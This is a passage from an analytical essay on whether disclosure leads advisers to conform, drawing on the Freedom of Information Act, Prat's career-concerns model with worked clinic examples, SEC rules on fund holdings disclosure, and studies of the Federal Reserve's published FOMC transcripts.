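Tony Blair thought that Britain's Freedom of Information Act made people cautious about recording frank conversations, and David Cameron and Liz Truss also objected to its effects on government. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, replies that a prime minister's belief in a chilling effect doesn't show that one exists. His research in central and local government found no sign of it among officials. If anything, they took record keeping more seriously, because they expected more trouble over a missing record than over an embarrassing one. The use of sections 35 and 36, which include exemptions for policy making and frank advice, had not jumped either.

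Worthy did find signs of it among senior politicians. A public inquiry in Northern Ireland learned that people had kept no records of some meetings to frustrate information requests. During the pandemic, the Welsh politician Vaughan Gething wrote that he was deleting a group's messages because an information request could cover them.

Other British evidence is similar. The Constitution Unit at University College London interviewed many officials and concluded that the Act had not harmed the quality of advice. But *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that the Unit also found written records that were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. *The Governments Freedom of Information commission tilts the political discussion towards damage*, published by Democratic Audit, describes research that found a few examples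 of changed behaviour but nothing systematic. A parliamentary committee heard from former ministers and senior civil servants who believed in the chilling effect, but it found very little evidence either way and rejected any reduction in the Act's scope, according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*.

These findings are reassuring about record keeping, but they are weaker evidence about conformity. An official who conforms may write a full memorandum, file it properly and recommend whatever people expect of a competent official. Counting records or claimed exemptions would not show that he had left out his doubts. The Constitution Unit did ask about the quality of advice, but it asked the people who gave it, and an official who shaded his opinion to protect his reputation has the same reason to shade his answer to an interviewer.

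In a 2015 British case about risk registers for a welfare reform, a lower tribunal criticised the government for offering no concrete examples of officials becoming less candid for fear of disclosure, known as "chilling". Judge Jacobs overturned its reasoning, partly because civil servants who are being circumspect leave no written record of it, as Local Government Lawyer explained. He had a point, but if nobody can expect evidence of chilling, a department can claim it in every case.

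Tribunals have been less sympathetic to the narrower argument that officials will stop writing things down. In *Record keeping arguments*, the ICO, Britain's information regulator, describes a case in which a tribunal heard that officials in central government might advise ministers orally for fear of disclosure. It also heard that this was bad practice and that managers could correct it, as they apparently had in local government. However, it is much harder for managers to make officials record what they really think than to make them keep a written record.

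On this evidence, disclosure leads senior politicians to hold some conversations off the record. Nobody has shown that disclosure makes officials' advice worse, but the available methods would probably miss the kind of harm Prat describes.

### How often must the results be visible?

In Proposition 4, Prat shows when a principal can observe more of her agent's actions without leading him to ignore his signal. In his main model she always learns the result. Here she learns it only with some probability, and she sees the action with another, independent probability. Prat's example is a health system reform, whose provisions are visible at once but whose effects take years to appear. He proves that the agent follows his signal as long as the chance of observing the action stays below some limit, and that this limit never falls as the result becomes more likely to be observed. An agent who fakes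 the smart signal will often turn out to be wrong, but this deters him only if the principal is likely to learn the result.

In the clinic example from the previous section, let *r* be the chance that the director learns whether the treatment was right, and *s* the chance that she sees which treatment the doctor chose. Suppose that a doctor's scan shows no sign that the patient needs surgery, and that the director expects doctors to follow their scans.

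If she learns only the result, honesty pays. Prescribing tablets gives him an expected reputation 4/45 higher than operating does. If she learns both the result and the treatment, operating is better for him by 2/9. If she sees only the treatment, operating is better by 4/15, because an unnecessary operation then costs him nothing. Weighting each case by its probability, he prescribes tablets if

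*r*(1 − *s*) · 4/45 ≥ *rs* · 2/9 + (1 − *r*)*s* · 4/15.

Multiplying both sides by 45 and collecting the terms in *s* gives

*s* ≤ 2*r* / (6 + *r*).

If the director always learns the result, she can look at the treatment in at most 2/7 of cases, or about 29 per cent. If she learns the result half the time, the limit falls to 2/13, or about 15 per cent. Prat does not calculate these limits, but they follow from his example once the belief after a failure is corrected to 1/3.

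The limits are much looser if good doctors are also better at recognising patients who need only tablets. Suppose good doctors raise false alarms in 20 per cent of these patients instead of 50 per cent, which was enough to satisfy condition (4). The same calculation then gives a limit of 44*r* / (21 + 12*r*), up to a maximum of 1.

| Chance of learning the result | Highest safe chance of seeing the treatment, original example | The same, with 20 per cent false alarms |
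|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 3/4 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1 |

The limit is zero in the first row, so the proposition is wrong that it is above zero in every case. If the director never learns any results, even a tiny chance that she will see the treatment is enough to make the doctor operate.

The table also gives some support to the Supreme Court's distinction between regular and infrequent disclosure. Advice can stay honest despite a small chance of disclosure if the adviser also expects people to learn how the advice turned out. But how small the chance must be depends heavily on the adviser's skills, and the Court had no information about those skills.

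Prat concludes that governments should not reveal an action, or the intention to take it, before people can observe its consequences. His proposition is about how often the principal observes actions and consequences, and does not directly cover when. To apply it to timing, suppose that the clinic opens a patient's file only if the result comes in. The director then learns either both the treatment and the result or neither. If she learns neither, the doctor's reputation does not change, so he chooses as he would if she always saw both. He is honest exactly when condition (4) holds.

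Waiting therefore solves the problem for only some advisers. With 20 per cent false alarms, the clinic can safely open every file whose result is known, even if it learns the result for only one patient in ten. It could safely open every file immediately only if it learned at least 21/32 of the results, about two-thirds. In the original example, waiting does not help, because a doctor who operates looks better on average even after the director knows how the patient fared. The director would have to keep five in seven of the files with known results permanently closed.

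A delay works differently if it outlasts the adviser's career, because by then he no longer cares how the record affects his reputation. The Convention's records stayed sealed for thirty years, which would have been long enough for many of the delegates, but the Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after five years, which may be too soon.

Prat's model also leaves out voters' need to judge a government before the results of its policies are known. The results of a health reform may take ten years to appear, and voters may have to choose a government twice in that time. If the advice stays confidential until then, they cannot find out before either election whether ministers ignored a warning. In the model, the principal loses only information about the agent's ability by waiting, and Proposition 4 does not establish how much of it she loses. Prat compares only an equilibrium in which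 the agent always follows his signal with one in which he always takes the likeliest action, and could not rule out others in between.

### When showing the results does harm

Letting people see results has always helped in the cases discussed so far, but Fox and Van Weelden found that it can do harm when one kind of error is much worse than the other, because it pushes the adviser towards the choice most often right.

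A calculation with illustrative numbers shows the effect. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 need an operation. Missing one of them does ten units of harm, and an unnecessary operation does one. Half of the doctors are able and always know who needs surgery. The other half are weaker and have only a scan that is right 80 per cent of the time. Doctors know which kind they are, and they care about their reputations and, very slightly, about their patients. The director always sees whether a doctor operated. In one version she also learns who needed surgery, and in the other she does not.

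The weaker doctor sees a worrying scan in 260 patients, 80 of whom need the operation. If the director never learns the results, the weaker doctor can hide his weakness by operating on 100 patients, as many as an able doctor would. If he operated much more often, an operation would begin to suggest a weaker doctor. Because he cares a little about his patients, he chooses the 100 from those with worrying scans, and about 31 of them need the operation.

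Now suppose that the director learns the results. A worrying scan means a 31 per cent chance that the patient needs surgery. If the weaker doctor operates and is right, the director will be sure that he is able, because in this equilibrium only able doctors operate. If he is wrong, whether or not he operates, she will be sure that he is not able. His expected reputation from operating is therefore 0.31. If he doesn't operate, there is a 69 per cent chance that he is right, in which case she still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is able. His expected reputation from not operating is therefore 0.35, so he never operates.

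| Weaker doctor, per 1,000 patients | Right decisions | Missed operations | Unnecessary operations | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results hidden | 862 | 69 | 69 | 762 |
| Results shown | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| If he always followed his scan | 800 | 20 | 180 | 380 |

Showing the director the results makes the doctor right more often but leaves his patients worse off. It also lets her identify and replace weaker doctors, because each missed operation exposes one. If the results are hidden, she cannot tell weaker doctors from able ones because both operate exactly as often. Whether she is better off overall with the results depends on how much she values being able to replace weaker doctors. If she cares mainly about the present patients, she should prefer not to see the results.

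The example also shows that "decision quality" can mislead as a measure of advice, at least when it counts only how often the adviser is right, because the best policy for these patients has the lowest success rate of the three. A hospital that publishes success rates could correct for this by giving missed operations ten times the weight of unnecessary ones, but only if doctors' reputations depended on the weighted score.

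Fox and Van Weelden warn against showing the principal both the action and its consequences when one state is much more likely than the other. Delayed release does this, since the principal opens the file once the results are known. Many warnings from advisers concern rare and costly events, such as a bank failure or a dangerous side effect, and in these cases opening the file later may not be enough to keep advisers honest.

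### Vetoes that outsiders cannot see

An organisation can also keep part of its decision process permanently confidential while letting everyone see the results of its actions. In the model by Lukyanov and colleagues, the confidential part is an internal reviewer's veto of a bad project. The employer always knows about the veto, and Lukyanov and colleagues ask whether outsiders, such as firms that might hire the adviser next, should know too.

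Their adviser is too cautious because only a risky project can fail in public. A public veto doesn't make him less cautious. Like a failed launch, it happens only when he has recommended a bad project, so outsiders draw the same conclusion about his ability from both. If the veto is confidential, outsiders see only that the organisation launched nothing, and they cannot tell whether he proposed something risky or gave safe advice.

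In one numerical example, half of the advisers are highly able, and the organisation gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure, so it would like to launch any project with at least a 50 per cent chance of success. Without extra pay, the adviser recommends only projects with at least about a 52.5 per cent chance. The organisation can pay him to recommend riskier projects, and its best threshold after counting that cost is about 50.8 per cent.

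Suppose that the reviewer catches 4 per cent of the bad projects that the adviser recommends. The paper's formulas then imply that an open veto lowers outsiders' belief that the adviser is highly able from 50 to 40 per cent, while a confidential veto lowers it only to 49.9 per cent. Only about one in seventy of the cases without a launch involves a veto, and outsiders can't tell which ones. The suspicion is therefore shared with everyone who gave safe advice, and these cautious advisers each lose a little reputation.

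A confidential review reduces what the organisation must pay the adviser. Even an open review helps somewhat, because a vetoed project spares him his share of the loss from a failure. At a detection rate of 4 per cent, an open review removes about 57 per cent of the extra incentive he needs to reach the target, while a confidential review removes about 81 per cent. Lukyanov and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed target and if he still needs encouragement, an organisation with confidential vetoes will choose a review at least as thorough as an organisation with open vetoes would. This assumes that the review costs the same and prevents the same losses in both cases.

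That range is small in their illustration. A confidential review removes all of the adviser's excess caution at this target once the reviewer catches about 4.9 per cent of bad projects, a rate most organisations would hope to exceed. An open review does so at about 7.1 per cent. Beyond these points the adviser becomes too bold, and the organisation would have to reward safe advice to hold him back. Confidentiality can then raise the organisation's costs, because it protects him from the embarrassment that would otherwise restrain him.

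Lukyanov and colleagues deny that secrecy is better in general, and they cite research on committees in which secrecy pushes members towards their existing biases. Their result applies when the adviser is too cautious and the reviewer is not very good at finding the adviser's mistakes.

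## Investment funds that must reveal their holdings

A fund manager's action is the portfolio he chooses, and the consequence is the return it earns. Newspapers print the returns of major funds, but the holdings stay private unless the manager publishes them or a regulator makes him. A regulator can therefore let investors see more of the action without changing how much they see of the consequence, which is the change that Prat's model describes.

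Managers also have strong career concerns. Prat notes that a 1940 American law prevents mutual fund managers from receiving extra pay for good returns, so they gain mainly by keeping and attracting investors. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, describe the same motive among pension fund managers, whose pay rises with the amount of money they manage. Their clients usually choose new managers from those who beat the median over the previous three to five years.

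In Prat's example, a fund manager chooses between large established companies and small technology firms. If skill matters more in judging the technology firms, because their prospects are harder to assess, investors who can see the portfolio will treat technology stocks as a sign of a good manager. The manager may then buy them even when his own research favours the established companies.

But returns are much weaker evidence of skill than the outcomes in Prat's model. The pension managers whom Lakonishok and colleagues describe mostly promised to beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 2 to 4 percentage points a year. If a manager can beat it by 2 points a year on average, and luck gives his yearly result a standard deviation of 5 points, his four-year average still has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. About one such manager in five will therefore trail the index over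 four years. It would take 25 years for the standard deviation of his average to fall to 1 point, half his expected lead. A few years of returns therefore do little to deter a manager from faking the smart signal.

Prat uses this noise to support an objection from the fund industry. In 2001 its trade association, the Investment Company Institute, argued that more frequent disclosure would "focus undue attention on individual portfolio securities" and encourage short-term investing. In Prat's terms, investors would judge the manager by his choices long before they could judge the results, so he would choose whatever looked competent. But Prat adds that secrecy can help a manager enrich himself at his investors' expense.

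### Pension funds and mutual funds

In the pension plans that Lakonishok and colleagues studied, a company promises its employees a fixed pension, and its treasurer's office hires outside managers to invest the money. According to Prat, the treasurer's office chooses a manager only after he has explained his strategy in person, whereas mutual fund investors typically look only at yearly returns. The treasurer's office is also a professional investor with a lot at stake. If closer observation improved investment decisions, pension funds should do better than mutual funds.

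Lakonishok and colleagues examined 769 pension funds that invested in shares between 1983 and 1989. Excluding cash, the average fund earned 17.7 per cent a year before fees, while the S&P 500 earned 19.0 per cent. Weighted by size, the funds earned 16.4 per cent, so the large ones did worse. The average fund's 1.3-point shortfall is only borderline significant when tested on the seven yearly differences.

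Lakonishok and colleagues used other sources to compare mutual funds with pension funds, as they had not measured mutual funds themselves. According to the trade paper *Pensions and Investments*, 74 per cent of pension funds trailed the index over 1971–80, against 42 per cent of mutual funds. The mutual funds earned an average of 9.2 per cent a year and the pension funds 6.9 per cent. After adding management fees back to other estimates, the researchers cautiously concluded that mutual funds had done better from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s, by roughly half a percentage point to one point a year.

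Prat's model offers an explanation. Pension managers explain their strategies to clients, so they have a reason to choose what an able manager would be expected to choose. Prat's confidence in this explanation seems to have fallen. The abstract of his 2004 version presented the model as an account of "hitherto puzzling evidence", but the 2005 version dropped funds from the abstract and mentioned only "a potential link".

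The gap in raw returns may arise partly because mutual funds owned more small companies. Correcting for this would not necessarily close the gap, because some of the estimates already compared mutual funds with a benchmark that included small companies, while comparing pension funds with the S&P 500. Lakonishok and colleagues guessed that pension funds also favoured smaller companies, so the same correction would probably make the earlier pension results look worse. They were also wary of relying on the comparison because they found reports of poor mutual fund returns in 1983–89, a bad period for small companies.

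Another explanation is that the corporate treasurer who hires the manager may want a portfolio that is easy to defend to his superiors after a bad year. The manager would then choose conventional stocks because his client prefers them, not because he wants to look able. According to Lakonishok and colleagues, the treasurer's office avoids index funds because they would leave it with little to do. It hires outside managers partly to reduce its own responsibility for bad results, and consultants to help pick the managers. Someone investing her own savings in a mutual fund has no superior to satisfy.

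Later research with fuller data on costs and benchmarks reverses the ranking. American pension funds performed close to their benchmarks, while mutual funds of similar size fell well short of theirs, and differences in cost, risk and style did not explain the gap. This fits the common view that large clients who bargain and monitor get better service.

Prat's model also predicts that conformity makes it hard to tell good managers from bad. Some of the pension results fit this prediction. A fund in the top quarter one year had a 26 per cent chance of staying there the next year and a 27 per cent chance of falling to the bottom quarter. The worst funds earned more the following year than the best ones, 18.5 per cent against 17.6. But the same pattern would appear if hardly any managers had skill, and Lakonishok and colleagues found some consistency elsewhere in their data.

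Even a reliable gap in returns between pension and mutual funds would not establish its cause, because the funds differ in their clients, their holdings and how they win business, as well as in what clients see. To identify conformity, a researcher would need to show that the same managers choose differently when clients can see their portfolios. In Prat's model, disclosure causes conformity only if condition (4) fails, which happens when skill lies mostly in recognising one kind of opportunity. A researcher cannot tell whether the condition fails by comparing average returns.

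### Dressing the portfolio for its disclosure date

A required report usually lists what a fund held on one day. A manager can therefore buy respectable stocks just before that day and sell them just after it, a practice known as window dressing. Suppose he has lost money on shares in a chain of shops and missed a rise in a chip maker's shares. He sells the retail shares on 28 March, buys shares in the chip maker, lets the fund report its holdings for 31 March, and reverses both trades in April. His investors see a list of stocks that makes his judgment look good.

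Investors can sometimes detect a manager who bought winning stocks just before the reporting date to look good by comparing the disclosed holdings with the fund's return. If the listed stocks rose by 12 per cent over the quarter and the fund gained only 4 per cent, the manager probably did not hold them for long. But an honest manager who changed his mind about the stocks late in the quarter would produce the same gap.

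Window dressing differs from the conformity in Prat's model, because the manager still follows his own research for most of the quarter and only misrepresents it at the end. The investors pay for the extra trades. If he swaps a tenth of the portfolio and then swaps it back, his sales and purchases add up to 40 per cent of the fund. At a cost of 0.2 per cent of the value traded, this costs the fund 0.08 per cent each time, or 0.32 per cent a year with quarterly disclosure. With monthly disclosure it would cost 0.96 per cent a year, and he might find it easier to hold the respectable stocks all the time. More frequent disclosure could therefore reduce window dressing and increase conformity.

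Lakonishok and colleagues compared each pension fund's actual return with what it would have earned if the manager had stopped trading on the date of a snapshot. With funds weighted by size, trading cost them 0.42 per cent over six months and 0.78 per cent over twelve. With funds weighted equally, trading made almost no difference over six months and added 0.14 per cent over twelve. The test covers all trades after the snapshot, so any that reversed window dressing are counted together with honest mistakes. In a second set of data, managers who traded more earned higher returns, which puzzled Lakonishok and colleagues.

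A more direct test would compare funds' holdings in months that the public sees with their holdings in months that it does not. American funds already report their holdings for every month to their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the public sees only the last month of each quarter. If managers adjust their portfolios to impress the public, stocks that have recently done well should take up more of the portfolio in the third month of each quarter than in the other two.

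### The American rules in late 2026

Prat described a rule that made funds disclose their holdings every six months, but the SEC had adopted quarterly disclosure in February 2004, before his article appeared. The public has received quarterly reports of funds' holdings since then. In August 2024 the SEC decided to publish every month's holdings, but an industry group challenged the change in court and a new administration ordered a review of pending rules. The SEC then postponed the change until November 2027 for larger funds and May 2028 for smaller ones.

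In February 2026 it proposed to keep quarterly publication after all. The SEC's *Form N–PORT Reporting* (2026), named after the form that funds file, sets out the three versions:

| | In force | 2024 rule, postponed | February 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds file each month's holdings with the SEC | Within 60 days of the end of the quarter | Within 30 days of the end of the month | Within 45 days of the end of the month |
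| The public sees | The third month of each quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end | Every month, 60 days after it ends | The third month of each quarter, 60 days after the quarter's end |
| Snapshots published each year | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Business Law Today's *Current Month (July 2026)* (2026) included the amendments among the SEC's plans for further rulemaking, and the SEC's *Rulemaking Activity* index still listed them as a proposal in early September. Adopting them would keep publication quarterly. If the SEC does nothing more, monthly publication will begin in November 2027.

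If a fund's quarter ends on 31 March, the public may not learn of a purchase made on 1 January until 30 May. Under the 2024 rule, the January snapshot would reveal it on 1 April. A stock the manager bought in January and sold in early March would appear in two monthly snapshots but in no quarterly one.

Some exchange-traded funds must already publish their holdings daily, and many mutual funds choose to publish theirs monthly. The SEC cites an estimate that voluntary monthly reports made up about 56 per cent of American equity mutual funds' portfolio disclosures at the end of 2019.

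### Copying, front-running and the manager's own choices

The SEC's case for quarterly publication rests mainly on what outsiders can do with the information. They can copy a fund's strategy without paying for the research, which the SEC calls free riding. They can also work out what the fund is still buying or selling and trade ahead of it, which is known as front-running. Suppose a fund wants a million shares at \$50 and has bought 600,000 when its holdings become public. If other traders push the price up to \$51, the remaining shares cost the fund an extra \$400,000. The manager picked the same stock he would have picked in secret, so disclosure has not changed his judgment.

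Publishing holdings after sixty days protects a manager who finishes trading within that time. When Prat wrote, people thought such a delay was long enough to prevent both copying and front-running. The SEC now thinks some funds with large, concentrated positions need a longer delay. It also thinks the delay may not stop copying, especially as artificial intelligence makes it easier to infer a strategy from a series of snapshots of a fund's holdings.

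A sixty-day delay does much less to reduce conformity. The manager knows that investors will see his choices after two months, when his returns still reveal almost nothing about his skill. To remove the pressure to look competent, the delay would have to last until his returns were informative, which took 25 years in the earlier example. A disclosure rule can therefore solve most of the problem with outsiders while barely changing the manager's own incentives.

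Researchers could separate losses due to front-running from losses due to worse choices by looking at the stocks a manager finished buying before anyone could see the purchases. Front-running cannot have raised the price he paid for them. If these stocks perform worse after a rule requires more disclosure, his choices have probably got worse. Conformity would be only one possible reason, because the SEC also expects copying to discourage managers from paying for research. Private disclosure gives a cleaner test, because a treasurer who hears a strategy in confidence has little reason to pass it to rivals. Any harm to a pension fund's choices would then more likely come from the relationship between manager and client.

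When the required frequency changes, as it did in 2004 from two snapshots a year to four, researchers can compare the same funds before and after. This comparison alone does not separate the two kinds of loss, because a new rule exposes the manager to copiers and to his own investors at once. Comparing funds that publish often with funds that publish rarely is even less reliable, because the funds with the most to lose from disclosure choose to reveal less. The SEC's release includes a review of the economic research on holdings disclosure, and the SEC has also asked the public for examples and data on whether more frequent publication leads to front-running, lower returns or less research.

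If the monthly rule takes effect, larger funds will have to start publishing monthly six months before smaller funds, which will continue quarterly until then. Funds that already publish monthly by choice will see little change. Researchers could use these differences as an experiment, comparing how each group's portfolios change with the help of the monthly records that the SEC holds from before the switch.

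## The Federal Reserve's published transcripts

In 1993 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, changed its own disclosure with almost no warning, whereas regulators announce changes to the disclosure rules for investment funds long in advance, which gives managers time to adapt. The Fed's change affected the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates. The committee has nineteen seats, seven for the governors in Washington, one of whom is the chair, and twelve for the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. It meets about eight times a year. Everyone speaks at the meetings, but only twelve members vote at any one time.

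The Fed's staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. As Hansen and colleagues recount, the staff recorded over the tapes, but first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy. In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, pressed the Fed to become more open, and most members learned of the transcripts during a conference call on 15 October. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. It didn't formally adopt the same rule for new transcripts until February 1995, but from November 1993 members assumed the public would eventually read whatever they said.

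Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, heard every argument both before and after the change, so he learned nothing new about his colleagues from the published transcripts. The transcripts did give new information to outsiders, such as politicians, other economists and banks that might hire a former member.

Greenspan had warned Congress against publication. He said that members test new ideas in the meetings, reject many of them and change their minds as they listen. He feared that the record would be "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if members had to worry about half-formed thoughts becoming public. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) quotes another of his objections, that publishing talk about possible future decisions would provoke market reactions and reduce the committee's flexibility.

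A five-year delay largely deals with the worry about markets, because traders gain little from such an old discussion. It does less to protect candour, because Reserve Bank presidents serve renewable five-year terms and a remark can become public while the speaker still wants reappointment or another job. By then outsiders can also see the effects of the interest-rate decision and judge the advice alongside the result. As the clinic example showed, this keeps some advisers honest but not all.

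The case for publishing the transcripts rests on accountability, because nobody elects the committee's members and their decisions affect prices, mortgages and jobs. Even the European Central Bank, which Hansen and colleagues call the least transparent of the large central banks, accepts that public scrutiny gives decision-makers more reason to fulfil their mandate. Members might also prepare better if they expected an audience, a possibility Greenspan's warning leaves out.

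### Why newcomers should react most

Holmström's 1999 model explains why an audience might make people prepare. An employee's output depends on his ability, his effort and luck. Employers see only the output, and later pay him according to how able they think he is. Nobody, including him, knows his ability for certain. He works hard because a good result makes him look able. Employers expect this, so he doesn't fool them, but if he worked less than they expected, they would think him less able than he is.

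How hard a committee member works depends on how much one more result can change employers' opinion of him. A result changes their opinion little if it was largely due to luck, or if they already know him well. Publishing the transcripts reduces the role of luck, because outsiders can read what each member argued instead of guessing it from the committee's decision.

Suppose that outsiders have one unit of evidence about a new member and ten units about a veteran. A meeting adds one unit if the discussion stays secret and two if outsiders can read the transcript. The weight they give to the meeting is its share of all the evidence they have. Publication raises that weight from 50 to 67 per cent for the newcomer and from 9 to 17 per cent for the veteran, so the newcomer's incentive to prepare grows about twice as much.

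Hansen and colleagues treat this pattern as general, but it fails for someone who is almost unknown. If outsiders had only a tenth of a unit of evidence about him, publication would raise the weight they give to the meeting from 91 to 95 per cent. This is a smaller increase than the veteran's, because they would have judged him almost entirely on the meeting even without publication. Few people join the FOMC without a long public career, so the prediction is still reasonable for this committee.

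Newcomers also have more reason to conform, at least if they are unsure of their ability. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a career ahead of him and a family to feed opposes the governors more moderately. So after 1993, new members should prepare more and disagree less than their experienced colleagues.

### Spoken dissent

Votes understate disagreement on this committee. Iaryczower and colleagues found that between 1970 and 2008 members recommended something other than the final decision 22 per cent of the time, but voted against that decision only 7 per cent of the time. Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts of the policy discussions from 1989 to 1997. She recorded whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a lower or higher one.

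Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to test a model of committee members with career concerns. They examined what members said rather than how they voted, and found that members became less likely to voice dissent once they knew the Fed would publish the transcripts. Greenspan had feared this effect.

However, the finding rests on a comparison of the years before and after 1993. The earlier years included a recession, which may have given members more to disagree about. The Fed also issued its first statement announcing an interest-rate decision on 4 February 1994, according to Rugaber (2026) in *Warsh's gamble*. A simple comparison cannot separate the effect of publishing the discussion from that of announcing the decision.

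### What changed in the discussions

Hansen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of publishing transcripts from the effect of the economy by asking whether newcomers changed more than veterans. A recession affects everyone, so it should not by itself produce a gap between the two groups. Suppose a veteran goes from six statements a meeting to five, while a newcomer goes from six to four. The economy might explain one lost statement for each. Hansen and colleagues would attribute the newcomer's second lost statement to his greater concern for his reputation.

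They followed the nineteen members serving in October 1993, from four years before that date to four years after. This excluded the more academic economists President Clinton appointed later, who might have made the discussion more technical. They measured experience as years worked anywhere in the Fed, and their results compare a "veteran" with a "newcomer" who has twenty years less experience.

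Hansen and colleagues also separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, the economy round, members gave views of the economy that they had had weeks to prepare, and Greenspan said little. In the second, the policy round, Greenspan spoke first and proposed what to do, and the others had to respond. They expected extra preparation to show up mostly in the economy round and conformity mostly in the policy round.

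The researchers compared what members talked about using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same statements, without any groups specified in advance. It produced forty groups, many of them easy to recognise as topics, such as inflation, trade and commodity prices. It then estimated the share of each member's remarks that went to each topic.

Hansen and colleagues then used Meade's records to find which topics were associated with dissent. This let them estimate how likely a member was to agree with Greenspan, based on the topics that member had discussed.

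The table gives their main results. The last column repeats the comparison between newcomers and veterans around October 1990, when disclosure did not change. It uses only meetings from before the transcripts came to light. Results in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Round | Measure | All members, after 1993 | Newcomers relative to veterans, after 1993 | Newcomers relative to veterans, after October 1990 |
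|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | Numbers cited | +53.2% | +48.1% | (+47.5%) |
| Prepared | Time spent on data | (−0.7%) | +24.3% | (−17.5%) |
| Prepared | Similarity to the committee's topics | (+1.1%) | −7.0% | (+2.9%) |
| Policy | Words | +29.9% | (+17.3%) | +53.8% |
| Policy | Statements | −15.7% | −33.7% | (−18.7%) |
| Policy | Questions | −29.4% | −52.1% | (−24.3%) |
| Policy | Numbers cited | +44.6% | +77.8% | (−27.4%) |
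| Policy | Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | (−1.3%) | +3.5% | (−0.1%) |

In the policy round, the average member spoke for longer but less often, making about one statement fewer per meeting than the 6.3 he had made before. Members seem to have read out prepared speeches instead of answering each other. Some of the change may be due to the Fed's editors, who began lightly tidying the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions.

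### Did newcomers prepare more?

After 1993, newcomers cited more figures in the prepared round than veterans did and spent more time on data-related topics. They also moved away from the subjects the rest of the committee was discussing. Hansen and colleagues infer that newcomers had gathered more information between meetings.

The rise in figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same comparison around October 1990 gives an increase of 47.5 per cent, almost as large as the 48.1 per cent found here. Hansen and colleagues attribute the 1990 result to chance because it is not significant. When they added more members, the increase was 38.4 per cent, again not significant. But newcomers may already have been citing more figures than veterans before anyone knew about the transcripts. A longer record of private meetings would help to settle this, and Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues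 have built one from the transcripts of 1966 to 1990 in *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (2023, revised December 2025).

The result for data topics also disappears when Hansen and colleagues take their estimates from a different run of the topic model. The finding that newcomers raised different subjects from their colleagues is more robust, because it remains with the different run and the comparison around 1990 shows a small change in the opposite direction.

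Even if members really did quote more figures, they need not have done more work. Before each meeting, the Fed's staff send every member a book of forecasts and another on conditions in each region. A new member who wants to look well prepared can quote from these books without finding out anything his colleagues don't know. Raising a subject nobody else has raised is better evidence of effort, because he has to find it himself.

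### Did newcomers conform more?

In the policy round, newcomers made about 1.6 fewer statements per meeting, relative to veterans, than they had before 1993. They also asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics. The comparison around 1990 also shows declines, a little over half as large for statements and a little under half as large for questions, so part of the difference may have begun before 1993. The differences were larger when Hansen and colleagues excluded the governors and compared only the Reserve Bank presidents.

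A new president who speaks less often isn't necessarily hiding his opinion, since he could give his honest view in one long speech and then stay silent. But the committee would still lose the exchange Greenspan valued, in which somebody questions an argument and the speaker reconsiders it.

The evidence on dissent itself is weaker. Newcomers became about 3 percentage points more likely to agree with Greenspan, relative to veterans, but this is an estimate based on the topics they discussed. When Hansen and colleagues made the same comparison using records of who had actually dissented, the result was in the same direction but not significant. The topic-based estimate was also not significant when they used seventy topics instead of forty.

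These results do not contradict Meade and Stasavage, who found that dissent fell across the whole committee. But if career concerns caused that fall, newcomers should have changed most, and the direct records do not clearly show that they did. Dissent might instead have fallen because the economy was calmer, or because new and experienced members alike wanted to present a united front.

### Whose topics others take up

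If newcomers prepared more but held back more, their colleagues could have ended up with either more information or less. Hansen and colleagues tried to measure the net effect by testing whether newcomers became more influential. Their method resembles the way search engines rank web pages by the links they receive. A member scores highly if other members, especially influential ones, later discuss the same topics he did.

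Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence on what others discussed, both within a meeting and from one meeting's policy round to the next. They measured influence on the whole committee and on Greenspan alone. For example, if a new president spends a third of his prepared remarks on falling property prices, and Greenspan and two other influential members then spend more of the policy round on property, the new president's score for influence within the meeting rises.

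Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans after 1993. Within a meeting, their influence on the whole committee rose by 1.8 to 6.7 per cent, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured topic similarity. From one meeting to the next, their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent. Greenspan's attention mattered most, because the other members rarely if ever got a policy he opposed. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the effort effect was stronger than the conformity effect.

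The measure is too limited to support that conclusion. It records which subjects people discuss, but not whether the committee then set the right interest rate. The new president's score would rise even if Greenspan mentioned property only to say that the president was wrong about it, or if he took the president's advice and it turned out to be a mistake.

Conformity could also raise the score. Committees tend to discuss many of the same subjects from one meeting to the next, so if a newcomer takes up the others' topics in March, his remarks will resemble what they say in May, and he will appear to have influenced them. By one of the three measures of similarity, newcomers did move closer to the committee's topics in the policy round after 1993. The same measure gives the largest gains in influence from one meeting to the next, including the 12.4 per cent for Greenspan.

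This objection does not apply to influence within a meeting, because that starts from the prepared round, where newcomers moved away from their colleagues' topics. But the comparison around October 1990 weakens the evidence that this influence rose because of the change in 1993. It shows increases of between 2.4 and 7.8 per cent in influence on the whole committee. These increases are not significant, but they are at least as large as those after 1993.

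In their 2014 working paper, Hansen and colleagues wrote that transparency appeared to produce "a more informative deliberation process". They were more careful in the published article, adding that the gain in influence alone does not imply that monetary policy improved.

### Were the recommendations better?

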